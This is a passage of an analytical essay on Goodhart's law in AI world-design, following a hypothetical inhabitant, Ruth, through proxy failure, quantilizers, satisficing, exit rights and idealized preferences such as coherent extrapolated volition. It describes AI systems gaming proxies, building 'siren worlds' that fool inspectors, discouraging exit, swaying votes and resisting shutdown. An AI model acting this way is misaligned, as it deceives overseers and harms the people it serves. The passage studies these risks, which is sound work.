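A higher score can be a bad sign even when the error has nothing to do with the goal, because large power-law errors tend to overshoot a higher threshold by more. For example, among worlds whose true quality lies between 0 and 1, a world of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10 to score at least 10, while a world of quality 1 needs only 9. With one of the power laws that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use, an error that has to exceed some large amount will on average exceed it by two-thirds of that amount. Among worlds that score at least 10, those of quality 0 therefore average about 16.7, and those of quality 1 average only 16.

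Maximizing a measure can do harm even when the measure closely tracks the goal. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent. An AI that tries a hundred changes and keeps the highest-scoring one is selecting the top 1 percent. To do that safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995, which is far higher than any satisfaction questionnaire achieves.

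### Which kind of error a world-designing AI would face

Ruth's score can't go above 10, but its error can still be enormous. The error is the score minus the true value of her life, so it can be enormous if she answers 10 while her life is going terribly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the general point that when a measure has no extreme values, the heavy tail of its error comes from how badly things can go. It therefore matters whether any of the worlds that would make Ruth answer 10 are dreadful.

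When the measure's error depends on the goal, the worst results become possible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so the measure looks equally reliable everywhere. However, extreme errors are slightly more common in worse worlds. The highest scores come from the worlds with the largest errors, which in this example are the worst ones, so the expected value of the goal falls without limit as the AI selects higher scores. A plausible real case is a world that controls its inhabitants' moods or keeps them from learning things that would upset them, since such a world can be very bad and still get excellent ratings.

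Making a measure more accurate for some worlds can lead an AI to choose worse ones. Another comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes worlds whose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact for exceptional worlds, those more than 1 away from the average, but have an error with a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary worlds. An exceptional world can score 10 only if its quality is 10, which is 10 standard deviations above average. A world of quality 1 needs an error of 9, or 4.5 standard deviations, which is far more likely. The AI therefore ends up with ordinary worlds that have large positive errors, and their expected quality stays close to 1 however high the scores go. If every world had the same error as the ordinary ones, expected quality would keep rising with the score.

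El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommender whose user has a fixed underlying taste, but whose current taste shifts towards each recommendation they see. The researchers generated 100,000 versions of the recommender and chose between them using a measure that underestimated how easily the user's taste shifted. The measure had a 0.8 correlation with the true goal, which was how closely the recommendations matched the user's taste at the time. The version that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal. Another version would have scored 56,539 on the goal. The researchers caution that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems. Still, an AI designing a world would need to predict how its inhabitants will change, and in this simulation an error in one number describing such change led to a loss of over 98 percent of the available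 value.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) provides a little evidence about real measures. It examined two reward models, programs trained to predict which chatbot answers people will prefer. These are among the closest existing things to a learned satisfaction score. Across tens of thousands of texts, including many strings of random words and fragments, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set of results was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. If they were also independent of the goal, selecting higher scores would keep improving the true result. But Kwa and colleagues say independence seems not to hold in practice, and heavy tails are common enough elsewhere that future measures could have them.

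Their phrase "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to cases where the expected value of the goal falls back to what it would be without any optimization. One reader of the earlier post objected that returning to where we started isn't much of a catastrophe. One of the post's writers replied that the starting point depends on the system. For a chatbot, it is the model before training on people's preferences. For a very capable AI, it may be closer to a world picked at random from everything the AI could build, and most of those worlds would probably be far worse for Ruth than the one she has.

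### How much a safe objective would have to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines this difference between doing nothing and building a random world, for objectives that depend only on outcomes, as Ruth's nightly score does. A bad objective is more dangerous when the system pursuing it is more capable. A robot that moves at random will probably fall over and leave the world much as it was, but a superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective will rearrange the world to suit that objective and probably destroy most of what people value.

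They then prove that an objective must contain at least d ÷ p bits of information about people's values if a highly capable AI is to maximize it safely. Here p is the best chance that a capable AI could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might find itself in, and d measures the gap between an acceptable result and the result of pursuing a random objective. If the best outcome is worth 1, an acceptable result is worth 0.5 and a random objective yields about 0.01, then d is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

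That is less than a typical photograph, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe objective is out of reach. Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic numbers are far larger. For an AI that maintains software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the preferred ones were unattainable. Their pessimism depends heavily on these estimates.

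Marklund and colleagues' result also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People's values are more regular than that. If Ruth enjoys church bells at six, she will probably enjoy them at five past six. The paper partly addresses this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members have the same value, and it argues that the required information could still be enormous. But it assumes that the groups are independent and leaves more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. It also assumes that the designer fixes the objective in advance, so the result doesn't cover an AI that keeps learning what Ruth wants.

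### No date for failure

Most of these results describe what happens in the long run. Neth points out that they give no rate, so a proxy could fail next week or in ten thousand years. Working out the timing would require detailed assumptions about how the AI searches.

Two of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases show how much the timing can vary. In both, the error has a standard deviation only 1/256 of the goal's and follows the same power law. When the goal lies between fixed limits, the harmful effect begins once the AI is choosing the best of roughly 256 options. When the goal follows a power law with a lighter tail than the error's, the effect begins only once the AI is choosing the best of about four million. Ruth's operators would have to know the shape of both the goal's and the error's distributions to tell which case they were in, and they can't observe the goal.

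In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from similar considerations that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, which is well supported. They also think the strong effect is plausibly the default for AI systems under heavy optimization, because the favourable cases require narrow conditions. This claim is more speculative, since no one has measured how the errors of real objectives behave at the extremes, and the limited tests by Kwa and colleagues provide slight evidence against it.

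A proxy that eventually fails can still be useful for a long time. Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if raising it also raises true value near the present world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such proxies exist in their model. Small increases in a proxy raise true value if the proxy counts the features that would currently add the most value for the resources they use, and if the AI doesn't waste resources. Marklund and colleagues have a similar result, Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even very little information about what people value is enough for some proxy to improve on the starting point, if the AI's power to pursue it is suitably limited.

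This is why Ruth's operators can learn so little from an early success. Her score would have risen from 6.5 to 9 whether her life improved the whole time or was at its best in March and has got worse ever since.

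## The case for searching less hard and leaving inhabitants able to change the world

Ruth's operators can't tell from her score when her life stopped improving. They could look for a better score, or keep this one and make the AI search less hard for worlds that score well. They could also let Ruth leave, undo changes or help rewrite the AI's instructions. None of this requires them to know exactly what makes her life good.

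### Worlds that pass inspection

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in 2014 that an unlimited search for good worlds is dangerous even when people inspect the results. He imagined an evil superintelligent AI that can only design future worlds and show them to people. If people approve a world, it becomes real.

Inspectors can examine only a tiny part of a world, perhaps by walking through some streets, interviewing inhabitants and checking a few statistics. Their criteria are therefore far simpler than the world itself. This lets the AI design a *siren world*, which inspectors find irresistible but which hides terrible suffering where they will never look. In Armstrong's example, the world at first seems strange and a little frightening. As the inspectors explore it, they feel they are learning what goodness really is, and they find a convincing answer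 to every doubt.

The evil AI only helps to show that siren worlds are possible. An AI with no bad intentions would find them too if it searched through every possible world. Armstrong thought good worlds might outnumber siren worlds, because a siren world needs a huge system to hide its suffering. But the search could also find *marketing worlds*, where nothing is deliberately hidden but everything is devoted to seeming good. People there might spend all day announcing that they are happy in case someone is watching, which happy people don't do.

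If Ruth's operators become suspicious, they might add an automated audit, an interview and a visit from her doctor. An AI that searches for worlds that pass all three checks will find some. Each check rules out some bad worlds, but even together they are much simpler than the world, so they mostly give the AI more tests to pass. One commenter asked why anyone would pair such a powerful search with such weak inspection. The question is fair, since the inspectors could use AI systems of their own, but they would need a good reason to trust those systems.

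### Accepting a world that is good enough

Armstrong's remedy was satisficing, which means accepting a good enough option instead of seeking the highest score. People would decide what counts as acceptable, and the AI would pick at random among the worlds that qualify. Worlds that fool inspectors need very specific features, so they should be rare among acceptable worlds, even though they would score highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a large heap of apples in which only one is rotten, so a random choice is very likely safe. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes an agent that explores every situation it can reach and then settles at random in one whose observed reward is above a threshold. The agent does well if situations with real high rewards greatly outnumber those with false ones.

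The AI could also stop at the first acceptable world it finds. A commenter suggested this, and Armstrong preferred it to his own idea of examining a limited number of random worlds and keeping the best. His idea works only if the AI examines the right number of worlds. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable, and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world that would beat all the others. If the AI examines 10¹⁰² worlds, it can expect to find about 100 acceptable ones, and its chance of finding a siren or marketing world is one in 10¹⁸. If it examines 10¹²² worlds, it will almost certainly find some siren or marketing worlds too, and will choose one of them.

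These proportions are only an illustration. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with almost the right values could produce many worlds that look good but aren't. If such worlds are common, choosing at random gives much less protection.

Armstrong also suggested searching a small set of realistic worlds. Twenty-five important yes-or-no decisions produce 2²⁵, or about 33 million, possible worlds. For Ruth, the decisions might include whether her neighbours are real people and whether she can receive letters from outside. A set this small probably contains no marketing worlds, and it has a reasonable chance of containing a good one because people chose the decisions for their importance. Armstrong required that no decision hand control to an AI that itself optimizes for passing inspection. If one decision was whether to let the AI arrange Ruth's evenings however it liked, answering yes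 would bring back the unlimited search.

### Would a lower bar make anything else better?

Several commenters thought Armstrong had not shown that searching less hard helps. The highest-scoring world is probably not the best one, but it isn't necessarily worse than a random world that scores 7. Accepting lower scores allows worse worlds as well as better ones. If the score is the best available estimate of how good a world is, the top-scoring world still seems the best choice.

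Armstrong replied that pursuing a very high score usually takes effort away from everything else. A world with the most bananas possible probably has no apples. But as another commenter answered, settling for fewer bananas doesn't produce apples unless someone is trying to grow them. If Ruth's AI stops at a score of 8, it leaves some of her evening free, but it has no reason to fill that time with letters to her brother.

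Armstrong's reply is strongest when the AI starts from a fairly good life and gaining the last few points causes most of the harm, as in Neth's world of happiness and beauty. Stopping early then preserves friendships and habits that nobody measured. The reply is much weaker when the AI assembles a world from nothing. This matters because, as a further comment pointed out, choosing at random among worlds that people are likely to create differs from choosing among all possible worlds. People who build a village usually make room for friendship because they want it, whether or not anyone scores it.

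### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, developed a precise rule along these lines, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Her *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution, a set of options with a probability for each. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q of the total probability, and picks at random from the options it kept, in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 1, it copies the trusted distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to the options in that distribution.

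Keeping only a fraction q means dividing the probability of each remaining option by q. This makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as before, so expected harm can't exceed 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. For q = 0.01, expected harm can be at most 100 times as high. Suppose one in a million worlds in the distribution would be a catastrophe for Ruth. A 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a catastrophic world, whereas a maximizer might pick one every time. Taylor also showed that no rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

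The limit gives little protection against common harms. Suppose Ruth loses touch with her brother in 5 percent of the trusted worlds. The limit allows up to a hundred times that rate, which is more than 100 percent, so the quantilizer could pick such a world every time. It may well do so, because her score is two points lower on evenings when she writes to him.

An example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows how much depends on where the errors lie. It has five options with probabilities of 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 percent, and true values of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. One score wrongly ranks the two rarest options highest. As selection on that score gets harder, the average true value rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. Another score gives top marks to the commonest option, which is worthless. A quantilizer would get these average true values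 from the same numbers:

| Fraction kept (q) | Score overrates the rarest options | Score overrates the commonest option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the errors are rare, the quantilizer does very well with q = 0.2 but worse than no selection with q = 0.01, even though the limit on harm still holds. If the score overrates the most common option, choosing from the top half or a smaller fraction makes the result worthless. For Ruth, that option might be a pleasant evening in front of a screen.

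The operators would therefore need to know how common the harmful worlds are before choosing q, and they may not learn this from ordinary testing. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), two options make up 98 percent of a system's output, and the score ranks them correctly. A third option, which is the worst, makes up the other 2 percent and has the highest score. Someone who checked typical outputs would find the score useful, but a 0.01-quantilizer would pick the worst option every time.

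### Where trusted worlds might come from

MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. For a virtual world, the operators could base these weights on designs that people propose, descriptions of towns where people have chosen to live, or records of Ruth's life before the AI took over. People's designs might copy games that companies built to increase engagement. Real towns contain plenty of loneliness and abuse, so limiting those harms to a hundred times their usual level would offer little protection. Ruth's past is probably the safest source, but it would rule out most of the improvements a new world could offer.

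The AI also changes Ruth's world every night, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. If each night carries a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance over a year is about 3.6 percent. Changes that might each look ordinary could also add up to a life that no human designer would have proposed. Over ten nights, a particular sequence of changes could become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as in the trusted distribution. The AI could avoid this by planning the whole year at once, but the operators would then need a trusted distribution of whole years.

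A satisficing AI might also build a maximizing AI, since maximizing is an effective way to reach almost any threshold. A quantilizer has an advantage over a simple threshold here, because it should rarely build a maximizer if doing so is rare in the trusted distribution.

There is a little experimental evidence on quantilization. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested it in simulations of a car climbing a hill and a hopping robot, and in video pinball. Each task had a flawed score. For example, the robot earned points for leaning forward, so a maximizer learned to fall over. Quantilizers, which learned from high-scoring human demonstrations, beat the maximizers in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation of people only with the hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Most of the benefit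 may therefore have come from staying close to what people do.

Carey also proves that the quantilizer's guarantee depends on a limit to how good the unmeasured part of an outcome can be. If that part can be good or bad without limit, only copying the trusted distribution has any guarantee. A quantilizer might reject a letter that mends Ruth's relationship with her brother, even though the letter could be worth far more than the two points it takes off her score that evening.

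Companies that train chatbots often use a related method, which penalizes a new model for moving too far from an earlier one. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the errors in a score are heavy-tailed. The new model can behave like the old one almost all the time but occasionally produce something that gets an enormous score by mistake. Its average score can then rise without limit while its output gets no better. A quantilizer avoids this because it limits how much more likely each option can become. Marklund and colleagues note that such restraints also limit how much good an AI can do.

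### Changing the measure and knowing when to stop

The operators could also let the AI optimize a score, then give it a new one when the first begins to fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can lead to the best possible world, provided that the score at each step includes the features that would currently add the most and the least value for the resources they use, and everything else stays constant. In the world of happiness and beauty, suppose happiness is at 4 and beauty is at 2. Adding a little beauty then takes only a quarter of the resources needed to add the same amount of happiness. The AI would trade happiness for beauty until both reached 3.32, which is the best possible result.

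Neth objects that the operators would have to measure every feature and how much it adds to true value. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He still thinks changing the proxy over time can help, but the proof doesn't show that people with limited knowledge could do it well.

Using several measures at once is easier. Ruth's world might have to do well on her score, her sleep and her contact with friends. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites studies in which combining several learned measures, or using deliberately pessimistic estimates, reduced the harm from over-optimization. Neth worries that a set of measures can still miss something nobody knows how to measure. The measures may also share an error. If Ruth fills in three questionnaires after a warm bath, the bath may raise all three scores, so using three is not much better than using one.

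Neth calls his most modest proposal "chill optimization". The operators let the AI raise the score until they notice that things are getting worse, then stop it and look for a better measure. They only need to know whether life is improving, not by how much. In the world of happiness and beauty, stopping at the right moment could secure nearly all the possible gain. If raising the score does harm from the first day, stopping at least prevents further damage.

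But even the direction of change can be hard to see. Ruth may enjoy her free evenings for two years before she needs her brother and finds that they have become strangers. The operators would also have to know why her life got worse. If a close friend of hers dies, they might stop a set of changes that was helping her. They also have to be able to stop the AI. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this resistance is role-play. He still considers this problem more manageable than finding the right measure for every situation.

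*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a stopping rule that doesn't require anyone to observe true value. The rule treats the proxy and the true goal as directions and measures the angle between them. Suppose the proxy points north and the designers know that the true goal lies within 30 degrees of north. Any step within 60 degrees of north must bring the AI closer to the true goal. The AI stops once limited resources push its path more than 60 degrees from north. The rule can stop the AI much too early if the true goal lies close to the proxy, and in Ruth's case nobody knows the angle.

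Good results under weak optimization are also limited evidence about what will happen under stronger optimization. *Embedded Agency* suggests that different kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, with adversarial failures last. Tests can also miss adversarial failures because an adversary has a reason to behave well until testing ends.

### Letting inhabitants leave

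A designer could let the inhabitants respond to problems instead of relying on operators to notice them. Nozick proposed something like this elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined people creating worlds and moving freely between them. A world would last only if its inhabitants couldn't think of an available one they would rather live in. He favored letting people's choices filter out bad societies over having someone design an ideal one, because he doubted any designer could know enough about such different people.

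Being able to leave could limit how bad Ruth's life becomes, and she wouldn't have to explain what was wrong. But departures could also mislead the operators. Suppose nine inhabitants rate their days at 8 and a tenth rates hers at 2, for an average of 7.4. If the tenth leaves, the average rises to 8, although nobody who stayed is any happier. An AI that maximizes this average can therefore raise it by driving unhappy people out. The economist Albert Hirschman described a related problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that when the people who care most about quality leave an organization, it loses the members most likely to push for improvement.

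The operators could score every departure as zero, but that would give the AI a reason to make leaving unattractive, which it could do without locking anyone in. If Ruth hasn't practised her job for five years and no longer writes to her brother, she has less to go back to. She may also prefer whatever is familiar, as De Brigard's respondents seemed to when he asked them to imagine that they already lived in a machine. If the AI has also influenced what she wants, her decision to stay is even weaker evidence that the world is good for her.

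Exit works better if someone other than the AI protects it. An independent trust could keep a home and some money for Ruth outside, carry her letters, and arrange for her to spend a month there each year before she decides whether to return. The AI could still influence her decision by making the week before her departure especially pleasant, or by getting her so used to constant attention that ordinary life feels cold.

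### Undoing changes and rewriting the rules

The operators could save a copy of the world each night so that Ruth could go back to last month's kitchen or last year's neighbours. It would be much harder to restore a skill she has lost or a friendship with someone outside. Saved copies also help only if she regrets a change, and the AI may have shaped the feelings and information that would lead her to regret it.

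A stronger rule would make every major change expire after 90 days. Ruth would then live without it for two weeks before deciding whether to bring it back. She wouldn't have to notice a problem and complain, and she could compare recent experiences of living with and without the change. But if she missed the warm bath during those two weeks, it might be because it was good for her or just because she had got used to it.

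Inhabitants could also meet to revise the AI's instructions, including the score itself. They might notice harms that no individual can prevent, such as families drifting into separate simulations. In principle, a group could also judge changes more accurately than any one member. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a change was good, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if the AI has given everyone the same misleading impression, they may all make the same mistake, and the majority could be right no more often than a single person. The AI could also influence the vote by shaping the agenda or deciding who meets whom. If simulated characters can vote, it could control the result directly.

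If the AI's objective includes departures, reversals and votes, they also become tests to pass. Leaving them out helps, but it isn't enough if the operators try hundreds of designs and keep the one with the fewest departures, because then they are doing the searching themselves. They would do better to consult people the AI can't influence, such as former inhabitants and relatives outside, and to use what they learn to stop a bad design rather than to rank designs. These people are imperfect judges too, since former inhabitants left for a reason and Ruth's brother may simply want her home.

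## The case for designing around idealized preferences

Ruth's brother knows that he has twice asked the operators about her, and Ruth knows how her evenings feel. An AI could combine what they know, work out what Ruth would want if she knew all of it and had time to think, and then design her world around these idealized preferences.

The main reason to design around idealized preferences is that people often want things by mistake. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, describes someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it contains water, when it contains bleach. Handing over the glass would follow that person's choice but defeat its purpose. An AI that offers water instead is still using the drinker's own standard, so it needs no list of things that are good for everyone. The same method might also correct preferences that people have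 lowered to fit limited options. In another paper, Muehlhauser and a colleague concluded that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommended theories of this kind as a promising approach to machine ethics.

### Wants about wants

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt contributed to this case in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) by pointing out that people have wants about their own wants. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes his unwilling addict, who wants to take a drug, also wants not to take it, and wants to act on her desire to abstain. Frankfurt called this last want, about which desire should move her to act, a second-order volition. Someone with the same conflict who doesn't care which desire they act on is a "wanton". According to course notes from Pomona College, he thought the unwilling addict's will isn't free because it isn't the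 will she wants to have.

Frankfurt was writing about free will rather than well-being. He described the desires that actual people, not idealized ones, have about their own desires. An AI could still use his idea by siding with whichever desire Ruth wants to act on. At nine o'clock in the village hall, she wants both to play another round of cards and to go home and practise the cello. If she wants to act on the desire to practise, the AI would close the card table at nine.

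That helps only if her wants about wants are more reliable than her other wants. When Ruth thought about her evenings, she admitted that the cello was mostly her father's idea, so her wish to be a keener cellist may be the one that deserves less weight. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order want is just another want, and that Frankfurt hadn't explained why it should have special authority. Later philosophers tried to supply a test that wants of any kind could pass or fail.

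### What a fully informed Ruth would want

Richard Brandt proposed such a test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Ruth would repeatedly and vividly picture the facts relevant to a desire, at moments when they bear on what she does. She would need only the facts available at the time, and nobody could praise her, threaten her or appeal to her values during the process. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive. Desires that rest on false beliefs or on a few untypical childhood experiences would tend to fade. An AI following Brandt would predict which of Ruth's desires would survive and design for those.

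But learning the facts can also remove desires that a person has good reason to act on. crazy88 and Muehlhauser give the example of someone who wants to see a film and so should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of that person would already know the time and have no wish to look it up. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed person as an adviser. On his account, what is good for Ruth is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances and reasoned without error.

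Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. An AI following Railton would model a fully informed Ruth and build what she would want for the actual Ruth.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

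Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, extended the idea from one person to everyone. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a superintelligent AI would model living people in whatever detail it needed and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where these predicted wants agree.

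The condition that people be more like who they wish they were resembles Frankfurt's idea. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that somebody has to stop Steve from hurting others. Yudkowsky's AI can see that Fred hates Steve and has invented the justification. It can also see that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. It would conclude that Fred doesn't want Steve dead in the sense that matters.

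Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. A strong and clear preference among 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60 percent. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

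This AI's first job would be to work out what kind of AI, constitution or other arrangement people want next. Yudkowsky suggests that if they chose to live in a world it designed, it should set a small number of understandable background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone. He compares these rules to laws of nature. One present rule, which he would change, is that people age, weaken and die. Arbital's later entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* warns that the proposal is much too hard to be the goal of the first superhuman AI, which should carry out limited tasks instead.

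### A request for endless easy victories

Suppose Ruth asks the AI to let her win every game of chess. An AI that followed stated preferences would give her opponents who always lose. The four philosophical accounts could lead to different results for the same woman.

| Account | What the AI would need to find out | What it would build |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether Ruth wants to act on her wish for easy wins, or is rather ashamed of it | Opponents who really try, if she is ashamed of it |
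| Brandt | Whether the wish would survive if she vividly pictured her thousandth easy win, against someone losing on purpose | Easy opponents if the wish would survive, and real ones if it would fade |
| Railton | What a fully informed Ruth would want for the actual Ruth, who gives up a hobby after three defeats in a row | Opponents whom she usually beats but who sometimes beat her |
| Yudkowsky | What nearly everyone would want if they knew more and had thought longer | Perhaps a rule that no opponent secretly loses on purpose, with Ruth free to pick her own opponents |

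Railton's version requires the most detailed knowledge of Ruth. At one game an evening, her first run of three defeats will come after about 24 evenings on average if she wins 60 percent of the time, and after about 155 if she wins 80 percent. An informed adviser would weigh the risk of her giving up against the boredom of winning too often.

The adviser might also prefer that Ruth never learn how the AI chooses her opponents, since knowing could spoil the victories. The world would then satisfy her idealized preferences but might lack her reflective endorsement, because the actual Ruth could well object if she found out. A designer who wants both would have to add a rule against deceiving her or treat her informed objection as decisive.

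None of the accounts guarantees that Ruth gets a real game. If she still wanted easy victories after learning all the facts and reflecting fully, both Brandt and Railton would let her have them. People who think achievement is good for Ruth whatever she wants would call this a defect, while defenders of idealization would say it shows that they take her seriously.

### Can one mind compare every life open to it?

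Choosing among all the lives Ruth could lead takes far more information than choosing a chess opponent, and David Sobel argued in 1994 that no fully informed person could do it properly. As crazy88 and Muehlhauser present it, his argument starts from the claims that some lives have to be lived before anyone can judge them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. If Ruth has lived in twelve cities, for instance, she can't learn what it is like to spend a contented life in one village and never wonder about anywhere else.

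The idealized Ruth could avoid this problem by living each life, forgetting it before the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a village life among hundreds of others is very different from living it. The process might also drive her mad. An idealized Ruth who could cope with it might have so little in common with the actual one that her advice would no longer count.

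Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. What people notice and value in an experience depends partly on their character. A timid Ruth and a bold Ruth would learn different things from the same week at sea, and it isn't clear that a single person could take in both points of view and weigh them fairly.

To meet such objections, crazy88 and Muehlhauser suggest a parliament. The AI would simulate many versions of Ruth, each starting from a different time in her life or developing along a different path, and let them vote and trade with one another. No member would have to live a thousand lives or lose her memory. The parliament also addresses another of Sobel's objections, that Ruth's idealized views would change over time and give conflicting advice. But no member could compare her own life with all the others, and the AI would still have to decide which versions to include. One commenter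 asked why voting should settle conflicts within a person when few people accept it as the final word on conflicts between people.

The best reply is that a designer needs less from idealized preferences than a philosopher does. A theory that defines Ruth's good as the verdict of an idealized Ruth has to give an answer in every case, so one impossible comparison can refute it. An AI only needs an estimate that is better than the alternatives. It doesn't have to rank every possible life to find out that Ruth would object if she knew the AI was distracting her from writing to her brother.

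Yudkowsky also questions whether people are always the best judges of lives they have lived. In a comment on the post, he says that if he were addicted to heroin he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to give him heroin because of that future enthusiasm. This reasoning is sensible for heroin, but it could also be used to dismiss Ruth's enthusiasm for any new way of life that changes her, including a good one.

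### An adviser Ruth wouldn't recognize

Suppose a perfectly informed Ruth wants the actual Ruth to give up music, but can't explain why in terms the actual Ruth would understand. The actual Ruth could reasonably ask why the informed Ruth's wishes should count as her own. Railton himself held that something can't be good for a person if it wouldn't appeal to her at all even when she was rational and aware. Rosati argued that a fully informed self may be too different from the actual person to have any authority over her.

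Sobel's last objection is that the idealized Ruth, used to near-perfection, might decide that the actual Ruth would be better off dead, much as a brilliant person might dread living with severe brain damage. Yudkowsky attributes this to how people judge changes, since a loss typically hurts about twice as much as an equal gain pleases. He would have the AI correct for this, so that the idealized Ruth judges the actual Ruth's life by what it contains instead of by how far it falls below her own. Another commenter thought the idealized Ruth would simply recommend helping the actual Ruth improve.

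Designing around idealized preferences also carries a political danger. Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that people who claim to speak for someone's "true" self can ignore what the person says, and even use force against them in the name of their freedom. An AI could likewise dismiss every complaint from Ruth as something she would withdraw if she knew more.

Yudkowsky takes this danger seriously. He thinks a helpful friend shouldn't go beyond what the other person would readily agree to, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". For an AI, he considers the *distance* between a person and their idealized wishes, meaning how hard those wishes would be to explain to them. The greater the distance, the less the AI should actively do based on those wishes, though they would lose less of their weight as warnings.

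Keeping Ruth's idealized self close to her actual self protects her from having a stranger's preferences treated as her own, but it also gives up some of what idealization was supposed to achieve. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. An AI that proposed only what they would readily accept would not have challenged that prejudice.

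### Which idealized Ruth?

Fred's hatred of Steve was an easy case because Fred had already rejected it. In harder cases, different ways of idealizing a person may give different answers, and there must be some way to choose between them.

Most inquiries try to get some fact right. David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) argues that we trust someone with an accurate watch because the watch tracks the time. People who think Ruth's attitudes themselves make things good for her can't defend idealization this way, because on their view there is no independent fact for the idealized Ruth to track. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that if whatever answer an inquiry reaches counts as right, it is too unconstrained to be inquiry in the normal sense.

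The order in which Ruth learns things might matter, for example, even if she ends up knowing the same facts. She could learn ten facts in 3,628,800 different orders. If she first reads her brother's letters and then hears how much her neighbours rely on her, she may decide to leave. If she hears about the neighbours first, she may decide to stay before she opens the letters.

The designer could let Ruth choose how the AI idealizes her, but she may have no settled view, and any view she has could be mistaken. Asking the idealized Ruth to choose is circular. Her approval is also a weak test, since a brainwashed Ruth would probably approve of the brainwashing. Yudkowsky accepts that we can't define wisdom as whatever we would call wisdom if we were wiser. He instead starts with simpler improvements, such as knowing more and thinking faster, and uses the result to refine the method.

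Simpler improvements still need limits. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a rotating spiral pattern that could change someone's values by effectively hacking their brain. The entry would exclude this by using people's own standards for telling a valid argument from something that merely changes their minds. Most people would reject the spiral, but a novel with no false statements could be a harder case. It might turn Ruth from generous to selfish, and afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes.

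Dorsey, another philosopher, argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked how much the roles of idealization can differ. Idealization is well justified when it corrects a factual mistake about how to get something Ruth already wants, as with the bleach, but it is much harder to justify when it has to determine what she wants for its own sake.

Defenders can accept much of this. The possible idealized Ruths may disagree about whether she should play cards or the cello, but very few of them would want her to lose her brother through distractions she never noticed. Arbital recommends relying on the same kind of agreement for humanity as a whole. If people's idealized wishes agree that nobody should be killed but differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent killing but not intervene over toppings.

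### Would two people's idealized values agree?

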